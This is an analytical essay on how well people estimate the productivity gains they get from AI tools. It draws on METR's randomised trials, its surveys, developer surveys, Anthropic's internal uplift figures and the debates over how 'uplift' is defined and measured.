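Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, that AI speeds up work on new code but that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature projects. This would explain many of the conflicting results, but they call it a conjecture because no study they reviewed was designed to test it.

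The choice of tasks may also have made AI look less useful than it was. Developers told METR that their tasks were normal for the project but somewhat small. The participant who described his distractions also said he had left out important or daunting tasks because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI. He said he had also left out large, open-ended tasks because they were hard to define in advance. Task selection was a bigger problem in METR's late-2025 follow-up.

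These objections mostly question whether the measured slowdown shows how useful AI is in general. They are a much weaker excuse for the developers' inaccurate estimates, which were about the same tasks. If the developers were slow because they were new to Cursor, they were also too new to notice that it was slowing them down. Likewise, if AI is poorly suited to mature projects, the people who knew those projects best failed to recognise it.

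A more relevant objection to the estimates is that developers may do more work in each task when they use AI, such as adding extra tests or fixing a related problem. They would then be right to feel more productive even though the task took longer. They did write 47% more code with AI, relative to how long they had expected the tasks to take, but with so few tasks this difference could be chance, and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who said that AI had led them to do more were also slowed down less than the others, whereas we would expect them to be slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

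### Test scores with AI

Outside programming, people also misjudge what they achieve with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to prompt ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least once per problem. At the end they guessed how many they had got right.

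Participants guessed that they had got 16.5 answers right on average, but the actual average was 13.0, so their guesses were about 27% too high. The guesses and scores measure the same quantity for the same people. The test is in one way simpler than METR's, because participants only had to judge answers they had just given.

Participants also overestimated ChatGPT. They thought it would get 17.7 problems right on its own, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. Participants may have assumed that their answers were good because the answers came from a tool they considered very good at logic.

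The participants were closer to the truth about how much ChatGPT had helped. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, which implies a gain of 4.9. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.45, which suggests the real gain was about 3.5. The participants were right that AI helped, but they overestimated the gain by almost 40%. This comparison is less reliable than the one between guessed and actual scores, because the people without AI were a different group.

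Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, which included its own group without AI and paid participants for judging their scores accurately. In the first experiment, people with more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at judging their own scores (a correlation of 0.21), so this gives us no reason to expect that people who understand AI well will judge their results with it better.

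### Speed estimates in other experiments

People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the developers in Peng and colleagues' experiment with Copilot did. Each developer worked either with Copilot or without it, so the researchers could measure the gain for the group but not for each person.

Becker and colleagues note that the task, building a very basic web server, is unlike most software work and probably similar to a lot of the AI's training data. The benefit may have been so large that even a cautious guess was in the right direction. The study is still good evidence that not every self-estimate is inflated.

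For the simple tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiments, people predicted a time ratio of 0.43, but the actual ratio was 0.91. The error factor of about 2.1 is larger than in METR's trial. But the people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so their predictions are more comparable to the economists' forecasts than to the developers' estimates after the fact.

### Surveys and activity logs

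Workplace studies often compare what people say with what their computers record. Stray and colleagues did this at NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public-sector organisation. They linked survey answers to two years of code changes from 25 developers who used Copilot and 14 who did not.

Copilot users rated the change in their productivity on a five-point scale from "major decrease" to "major increase". None of them reported a decrease, although many were submitting code less often than before. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the change in how often they submitted code (0.17, not statistically significant).

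The same developers provided both sets of data, but how productive they felt is a different quantity from how much code they submitted. A developer who solves a difficult problem in one small change may be more productive than one who submits ten. The developers also mentioned benefits that the logs would miss, such as getting stuck less often. With only 25 users, a correlation of 0.17 is also compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The study therefore doesn't show whether the developers were mistaken about their productivity.

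Comparing Copilot users with non-users at NAV IT would also be misleading. After Copilot arrived, its users submitted code more than twice as often as non-users, but they had already done so the year before. The more active developers were more likely to adopt the tool.

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, had much more data, but their comparison of beliefs with behaviour is weaker. They analysed two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors, half of whom used the company's AI assistant. They also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI tools, 82% of whom said that AI had made them more productive.

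In the logs, the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users, compared with 75 among the others. Deletions also grew faster among AI users, by 102 a month compared with about 8. AI users returned to the editor from other windows increasingly often, while the others did so less often. In the survey, about half of respondents had noticed no change in how often they switched between tasks.

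Comparing the survey with the logs doesn't establish that developers fail to notice what AI does to their work. The people who answered the survey were not the people in the logs, and only 67 of the 1,231 developers invited completed it. The two sources also measure different things, since a developer who types and deletes more could be either more or less productive.

| Comparison | Same people? | Same quantity? | How beliefs compared with measurements |
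|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early-2025 trial | Yes | Yes, time | Believed 20% faster, measured 19% slower |
| Law-school test, own score | Yes | Yes, correct answers | Overestimated by 27% |
| Law-school test, gain from AI | Partly, baseline from others | Yes, correct answers | Overestimated by almost 40% |
| Copilot web-server task | As groups | Broadly, gain in productivity | Underestimated |
| Short tasks with a chatbot | No | Yes, time | Expected to save 56 seconds, saved 7.5 |
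| Norwegian public-sector developers | Yes | No | Little relationship |
| JetBrains survey and logs | No | No | Cannot be compared directly |

The same difference appears in the wider literature. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and analysed 167 results from those that explicitly measured productivity. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures.

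We would expect this if people overrate AI tools, but there are other explanations. The two sets of results mostly come from different people and concern different things. The way researchers ask the question can also hide bad experiences. Someone who disagrees that AI improves their productivity may mean either that it made no difference or that it made them slower. That ambiguity cannot explain the NAV IT result, because the scale there let people report a decrease.

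### Direction and ranking

People can misjudge the size of a benefit and still be right that there is one. The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments were right that ChatGPT helped them, and the developers in Peng and colleagues' experiment were right that Copilot made them faster. But the developers in METR's study were wrong about both the size and the direction of the effect.

Nearly everyone says that AI helps, so being right about the direction of the effect is only limited evidence that people can judge their own speedup. Nobody at NAV IT reported a loss of productivity, and only two of the 62 people in the JetBrains survey did. People who always say that a tool makes them faster will be right whenever it does, even if they have noticed nothing about their own work. A claim of a small speedup is therefore weak evidence of any speedup, but a claim of a very large one is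 better evidence, because the estimate would have to be very wrong for the true effect to be zero.

People seem to be better at judging which tasks will take longer than at estimating how much AI will speed them up. In METR's trial, developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, even though the developers were wrong about how AI would affect their total time.

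The developers also had some idea of where AI would be most useful. They said it helped more with unfamiliar work, and the measured slowdown was smaller on tasks they had less experience with. David Rein, one of the researchers, said the developers were somewhat calibrated about how useful AI was on particular tasks. This evidence is tentative because it relies on small groups of tasks, but it suggests that developers' judgement about which tasks to give an AI may be more reliable than their estimates of the time it saves.

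Comparisons between people look less reliable. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people's guesses of their own scores had a correlation of 0.32 with their actual scores. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 correct answers and the highest-scoring group averaged 16, but their guesses differed by only 2.3. If one colleague reports a much larger benefit from AI than another, the difference may reflect how they judge themselves more than how much the AI helps them.

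The participants were not much better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person are compared, the right one had the higher rating about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. METR's developers did better at predicting how long tasks would take, perhaps because they had years of experience with similar work and learned how long each task took after finishing it. The people taking the test got no such feedback.

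## Whose experience is heard, and on which tasks?

People choose whether to use an AI tool, which tasks to give it and whether to tell anyone how it went. Even if they judged their own work accurately, these choices could make their reports a poor guide to what the tool does for other people or on other tasks. Although randomised trials are meant to avoid such selection effects, METR's second trial of AI coding tools still had them, because developers chose whether to join and what work to bring.

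### METR's second trial

The trial began in August 2025 and followed the same procedure as METR's early-2025 trial. Developers chose the tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become more common since the first trial. The 57 participants had a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR has data on more than 800 of the participants' tasks in 143 code repositories.

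METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, and that the new developers took 4% less. METR writes the first result as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, but the figure is the change in working time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
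|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Late 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed between the trials is somewhat better. The returning developers' time with AI, relative to their time without it, was about 31% lower than in the first trial (82/119 = 0.69). If we treat the two results as independent, a rough 95% interval for this reduction is 5% to 50%. But only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, so better tools may not fully explain the reduction.

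The new developers gained less than the returning ones, which is also a little surprising because METR had expected AI to help more on newer and smaller projects. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

### The developers who stayed away

METR considers these results an unreliable guide to how much AI helps developers, mainly because more developers than before refused to take part, as they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant in the first trial who was invited to the second felt "torn" between helping to update the evidence and continuing to use AI.

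METR paid $50 an hour this time, down from $150, and thinks the lower pay also put people off. But its interviews and surveys suggest the bigger cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

If the developers who stayed away would have gained more from AI than those who took part, the trial underestimates the average speedup. METR thinks this is likely, but their staying away doesn't prove it. The developers in the first trial also had high expectations of AI, and it slowed them down. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence of enthusiasm than a survey answer because it costs developers money, but they might do it because working with AI is more pleasant, not because it is faster.

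Whatever the size of the bias, the trial provides little evidence about the heaviest users of AI. METR points out that these users may be of most interest, and they matter especially for predicting how much AI will speed up AI research.

### The tasks they held back

Developers who took part could still keep some of their work out of the trial. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, though the share of tasks held back could be much smaller. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

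Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take three hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 64 hours to 28, a saving of 56%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no time saved. This can happen even if every time is recorded correctly and a fair coin decides which tasks are done with AI, because the coin is flipped only for tasks that developers submit.

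Developers also left some tasks unfinished after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it is. METR judged this to be a smaller problem than the missing developers and tasks, but it means the two groups of finished tasks no longer differ by chance alone.

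Some of the trial's other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some told METR that this made it hard to report how long a task had taken. Counting the whole wait as working time makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the minutes spent writing instructions leaves out the time lost switching between jobs. Developers also said that the work sometimes differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or the number of tests. The comparison of times understates the benefit of AI if developers used it to produce better-tested code, and overstates it if the code was messier.

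METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers, although the bias may be limited because the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority. It also thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based partly on conversations with participants. METR had designed its study to measure the speedup without depending on developers' reports, but it relied on such reports to interpret the measurement.

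### How much could be missing?

An outside analyst used METR's published data to examine how much the effect of AI varied from task to task and from developer to developer. Across the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time when developers could use AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

This gives some support to METR's assumption that AI helps most with the tasks developers were most reluctant to do by hand. The support is weak because the analyst deliberately chose a cut-off that favoured a large difference and did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were.

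The analyst estimated a speedup of 25% for the developer who gained the most. The statistical model behind this estimate pulls each developer's result towards the group average. That is sensible when each person has completed only a limited number of tasks, but it can also hide someone who is exceptional.

The analyst then roughly adjusted for the missing data. If half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the overall speedup would be about 20%. Half is probably too many, because METR found selection in only a minority of cases. But a task that takes two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, and nothing like that appears in the analyst's estimates. The missing tasks may therefore be quite unlike the observed ones, so 20% is not an upper limit. The data suggest a modest average gain on work that developers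 were still willing to do by hand, but provide little evidence about the rest.

Results could also vary widely between trials. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats METR's first trial as one of many that researchers could have run with different developers and projects. With no other trials of the same kind to compare, it estimates the likely variation from collections of medical and economic experiments. On that basis, repeat trials might find anything from a 55% reduction in working time to a 193% increase, even with no further progress in AI. The paper puts the probability that AI slowed people down on average at between 66% and 79%.

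This range is wide mostly because of the medical and economic experiments, so it does not measure how much the effect of AI varies. It does suggest one reason developers' accounts differ so much. Some accounts are probably mistaken, but AI may also affect different people's work very differently.

### Giving everyone the same task

METR considered several ways to reduce selection. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more would probably refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

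METR's pilot of November 2026 instead dropped the no-AI condition. Everyone used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to try to speed up the same AI training script, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back the task. METR also limited active human time rather than elapsed time, which should help with the problem of people doing other work while an agent runs.

The pilot's result was a 1.8-fold speed-up with Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. To calculate Fable 5's uplift over working without AI, we would have to multiply that figure by the uplift from Opus 4.6, which METR did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, the uplift from Fable 5 would be 2.7. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9 times their normal speed, it would be only 1.6. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results together, but an error in any one comparison would affect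 every later total.

The ratio also depends on when the comparison ends. People who speed up a script usually find the easy improvements first, so the participants with Opus 4.6 may have made little progress in their last few hours. In that case, participants with even a slightly better model could reach the same result several hours earlier. A time ratio of 1.8 is therefore compatible with a fairly small difference in how fast the final scripts ran.

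The biggest limitation is that everyone did the same task. This stops developers from choosing tasks that favour or disfavour AI, but the researchers chose a task whose result a computer can measure. AI tends to do well on such tasks, so the gain from a newer model might be smaller on work where success is harder to define. METR also published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

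*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a different way to do without a no-AI group. Researchers would estimate how long each task in a fixed set takes by hand, then time people doing the tasks with the latest AI. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take an engineer with 2022 tools about 80 hours. Timing 50 tasks that average an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per new model.

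The estimates of how long tasks take by hand could be badly wrong, which would make the measured uplift wrong too. If an engineer with AI finishes the interpreter in four hours, an estimate of 80 hours by hand gives a 20-fold uplift, but if the work would really have taken 40 hours, the uplift is only tenfold. This error would not affect a comparison between models. If the next model cuts the time to two hours, people are twice as fast with it as with the previous model, however long the task takes by hand.

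### Who speaks in public

Most people's knowledge of AI tools comes from posts, reviews and advertisements rather than trials. We expect people with strong feelings about a tool to write about it more often than people who find it moderately useful. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who try a new model, 200 love it, 700 find it somewhat helpful and 100 are disappointed. If one in ten of those with strong feelings posts about it, but only one in a hundred of the others, the result is 20 enthusiastic posts, ten disappointed ones and seven in between. The moderate users are 70% of the total but write only 19% of the posts.

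These numbers are invented, and the real posting rates could be quite different. If the pattern is roughly right, enthusiasts are overrepresented in public discussion, whereas METR's second trial lost them because they would not work without AI. We should then expect the posts to describe larger benefits than the trial found, even if every post is honest and METR measured every task correctly. Surveys with low response rates, such as METR's in 2026, may have similar problems.

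Reviewers also choose unusual tasks. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that Ethan Mollick, another widely read commentator, tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by asking it to do the most impressive thing it could and to start a profitable business. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence). Yet Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and is worth using mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks. Both opinions can be right, but someone who does ordinary office work and reads only Mollick's may expect too much from switching models.

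Companies have an interest in positive reports. Mowshowitz describes several rounds of customer testimonials in Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.2 and believes that AI wrote them. Even if customers had written every word, the company would still have chosen which statements to publish. If 200 customers test a model and only 5% are delighted, the company can print ten glowing testimonials. A testimonial can show that a model was useful for a particular job, especially if it describes the job in detail, but a page of them is almost no evidence of how often customers are satisfied.

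Staff at AI companies often have more experience with the tools than anyone else, but they also have a stake in them. Anthropic published figures with its model Opus 4.5 in which its "power users" reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. In November 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk drew attention to these figures and said he suspected the reported uplift was inflated.

The choice of group may matter as much as any exaggeration. People are more likely to become power users if a tool suits their work, so even accurate estimates from them would be too high for their colleagues. A summary can easily omit that the estimates came from power users. For example, wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted Wijk's post in full but introduced the figures only as a two- to threefold speedup that Anthropic's researchers estimated for their work.

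### A survey result that fell from 68% to 26%

Surveys can reach people who would never post about AI, but their results are difficult to compare over time. Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveys developers every year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% said their work had noticeably less friction than before AI.

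Chance cannot explain a drop this large. Atlassian's *Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, so the random error in the 68% figure is only about two percentage points. But reporting the share above a cut-off can make a change look more dramatic than it is. If the answers in each year followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five hours, the average would have fallen from about 12.3 hours to 6.8. That is still a big fall, but many developers would have changed their answer by only a few hours.

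The tools are very unlikely to have become less capable, since models improved quickly on benchmarks over the same period and METR came to believe that developers were getting more out of them. A change in who answered could explain part of the drop. For example, developers who took up AI later may have less use for it, which would bring the average down.

A different mix of countries, jobs or companies among the respondents could have contributed to the drop, but the change would have to be drastic to explain all of it. If the kind of people who answered in 2025 still reported saving ten hours at the same rate, they could make up at most 38% of the 2026 sample (26 divided by 68), and only if nobody in the other 62% reported saving that much.

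Developers may also have become more realistic. Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, yet about 60% of developers at BNY Mellon estimated that Copilot saved them less than one hour. The two surveys covered different people and tools, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 68% figure. If developers overestimated their savings in 2025 and later noticed how much time they spent on prompts and corrections, their estimates could fall even while the tools were helping them more. Developers who have used AI for two years may also have forgotten how long the work used to take, or may compare this year's tools with last year's instead of with no AI.

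Finally, the savings themselves may have shrunk. Agents can produce a lot of code, which somebody has to check. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* (Harris, 2026) describes Atlassian's finding as mixed gains and growing frustration, with problems elsewhere in the development process using up the time saved on coding. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's remark about bottlenecks in research, but it also suits Atlassian, which sells software for organising teams. Even if it is right, the change would be in how companies use AI, and the models could have improved throughout.

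To tell these explanations apart, Atlassian would need to ask the same developers the same question in both years and time some of their work.

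## What does "three times more productive" mean?

People who say that AI makes them three times more productive could mean any of at least five quantities, whose true values can differ widely even for one person in one week.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift | How many times longer would the same tasks have taken without AI? |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable is the person's total output with AI than without it? |
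| Worth in copies | How many people with the same skills, but no AI, would the team need in this person's place? |
| Company-wide labour speed-up | How many times faster would all staff have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now? |
| Pace of the organisation | How many times sooner does the company reach its goals? |

In METR's experience, people often think of speed when asked about productivity. Employers and forecasters usually want to know one of the other quantities, most of which tend to be smaller.

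### Extra work that AI makes cheap

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and, before AI, spent all 40 on ordinary work. With AI, the developer spends 36 hours on ordinary work, at the usual speed, and 4 hours building dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 40 = 76 hours, so the speed uplift is 76/40 = 1.9. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 4 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth the same as before, and the value uplift is 1.0.

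We can work out roughly what the dashboards are worth from the developer's choices. A sensible developer would not spend 4 hours on them unless they were worth at least 4 hours of ordinary work. The developer did not build them when they would have taken 40 hours, so they are probably worth less than 40 hours. If they are worth *v* hours of ordinary work, the value uplift is (36 + *v*)/40, which is between 1.0 and 1.9.

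METR (2026) generalizes this argument. It distinguishes old tasks, which people would do without AI, from new tasks, which they choose once they have it. For either set, METR defines uplift as the total time the tasks take without AI divided by the total time they take with it. Value uplift should lie between the two results. Uplift on old tasks understates it by leaving out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks overstates it, because it counts all the hours that work would take by hand, when nobody may have been willing to spend that long on it. Economists have long used the same reasoning to bound how much a change in prices affects the cost of living.

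The limits are further apart when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each with or without AI, and code changes, which take five hours each by hand but one hour with AI. The value of the engineer's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer produces the most value by splitting an eight-hour day evenly between the two tasks.

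| | Documents | Code changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 | 1.67 |
| New tasks | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 3.00 |

The value of a day's work rises from √3.2 to √16, a value uplift of 2.24. This engineer could truthfully report being three times as fast when the work is only a little over twice as valuable. If AI only doubled the speed of coding, the three figures would be 1.33, 1.41 and 1.50, so it would hardly matter which one the engineer reported.

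The argument assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time where that time is most valuable. METR's early-2025 trial is a reason to doubt this, since developers there kept using AI while it slowed them down. If our developer builds dashboards for fun and they are worth only 2 hours of ordinary work, the value uplift falls to 38/40 = 0.95, while the speed uplift is still 1.9.

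METR calls tasks "Cadillac tasks" if people do them only because AI has made them easy and they add little value for the time they appear to save. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, 27% of the work that employees did with Claude was work they would otherwise have skipped.

METR (2026) also found a lot of extra work when it analysed 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each session's successful output. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff had spent gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that three and a half of them were work they would not have done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

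METR treats the range of 1.5 to 13 as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. The estimate counts extra work and leaves out tasks that staff did without Claude Code, and the language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for the same days, all of their estimates were lower than the model's. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, which may have been a real gain in productivity or a way to get through more low-value work.

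Extra work can still be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes more than 800 fixes by Claude in April that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the project had taken up that engineer's whole month, the speed uplift would have been 48. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of clean-up, which suggests it did not consider the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time.

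### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to measure both speed and value in a survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months.

METR measured speed by asking respondents how long their tasks would have taken without AI. It asked about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR told respondents to count as valuable whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

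The median answer was 3x for speed, but between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions. METR had expected speed to be higher than value, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. It had in mind academics who use AI to build small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. An academic who spends a tenth of the week on such a website and works at the usual speed otherwise already has a speed uplift of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

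Answers to the three value questions differed noticeably, and more than they should have. Someone who would produce half as much value in a month without AI would need two months to match what they produce with it, so the questions about months and fractions should give the same uplift. The question about copies did not clearly give the highest numbers, although METR had expected it to because several people sharing one job have to coordinate. Small differences between surveys with different wording therefore probably mean little.

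When METR also asked about value uplift at other dates, the median respondent put it at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what people said at the time, but the developers in METR's trial also believed then that AI was making them faster, so it is weak evidence of a real gain. Respondents apparently expect uplift to grow more slowly, by 25% in the coming year after about 54% in the past one, even though the tasks that AI can complete are getting longer very quickly.

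The sample is probably unrepresentative. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, but from a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts. About 70% of respondents received payment, and half regularly used Claude Code. Heavier AI users reported larger gains, so if they were also more likely to respond, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group it examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know its research on overestimation and correct for it, which would make their answers more accurate than other people's. But they may also correct too much, or do work that AI helps with less.

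METR then examined the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of another two because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

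These seven claims have almost no effect on the medians. METR considers the medians plausible but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought about the questions for longer. The 1.49-fold error in METR's early-2025 trial was in judging time, and we do not know whether people misjudge value by as much.

### Parts of a job that AI does not speed up

A reported uplift may also cover only the part of a job where AI helps. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a job and AI makes it four times as fast. In a 40-hour week, coding shrinks from 16 hours to 4, while the other 24 hours stay the same. The same work now takes 28 hours, so the whole job is 40/28 ≈ 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only about 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

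The calculated uplift also depends on whether the share of time spent coding is measured before or after AI. A researcher who says that coding is half the job and that AI makes it four times faster could mean either. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours a day coding with Claude Code, at four times the usual speed, and 4 hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the uplift is 2.5. If the researcher had instead spent half the day coding before AI, those 4 hours would shrink to 1, the day's work would take 5 hours, and the uplift would be 1.6.

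Estimates for the whole economy have a similar problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic estimated that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for kinds of work that account for 11% of wages, and that it cut the time for each request by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard economic formula then gives a gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%.

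METR objects that the fivefold speed-up applies to the requests people bring to Claude. Someone might use Claude to write a memo when all the source material is at hand, but write other memos alone because Claude would help less with them. If the speed-up applied to only a quarter of the work in each category, and the rest went no faster, the same formula would give a gain of about 4%.

### The fourfold uplift reported at Anthropic

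In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey result in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had made available only to selected partners. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Technical staff had estimated how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean is an average based on multiplication, which a few enormous answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

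Anthropic took the result seriously and considered it consistent with its own experience of the model. But it cautioned that being more productive on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same amount, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that AI progress at the company was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as staff reported.

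Anthropic also had some evidence that first impressions of the model were too favourable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up these claims, the contributions appeared to be real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that people underrated.

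In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt questioned the fourfold figure. Taken literally, he argued, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He calls this company-wide speed-up "serial labour acceleration". A fourfold speed-up is worth more than four times as many employees, because some work has to happen in sequence and extra people have to coordinate.

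Greenblatt thought a speed-up of this size very unlikely. His best guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he believed well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5x than 4x. He gave no measurements to support these numbers and said his confidence was low. His most convincing point is that Anthropic had disclosed little about the survey, including what it asked and how long people spent on their answers.

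He also doubted that it would take ten times the reported uplift to double the pace of AI progress. In his model, the speed of AI research is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is how fast staff work and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double it, staff would need to work 5.3 times as fast, much less than the 40 times Anthropic's statement implies.

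The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast if staff worked four times as fast. With his preferred exponents, his own guess of 1.55x implies an increase of only about 18% in overall progress. Anthropic's two statements could both be right if the survey measured something much weaker than a company-wide labour speed-up. Greenblatt acknowledged that the survey might mostly reflect people's general impressions.

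Some readers replied that a company does not speed up by the average of its employees' gains. If AI widens the tightest bottleneck fourfold, the company can go only as fast as the next-tightest one allows. Employees who have just received a new model may also judge their speedup by the tasks that used to fill their day, and not yet notice the slower work that now takes up most of it. Another reader pointed out that the company can move people and money to the new bottleneck, so these limits may not last.

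In June, Anthropic gave more detail about its survey, which had polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent reported producing four times as much as they would without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many Cadillac tasks and so makes extra work a less likely explanation for the high figure. But producing more on a project is not the same as making faster research progress, and Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

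### An estimate based on code

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the uplift at Anthropic from code output rather than self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. Kwa's simplest model is *Y* = *N*^β × *O*^(1−β), where *Y* is a researcher's total output, *N* is code, *O* is everything else and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped only with code, total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

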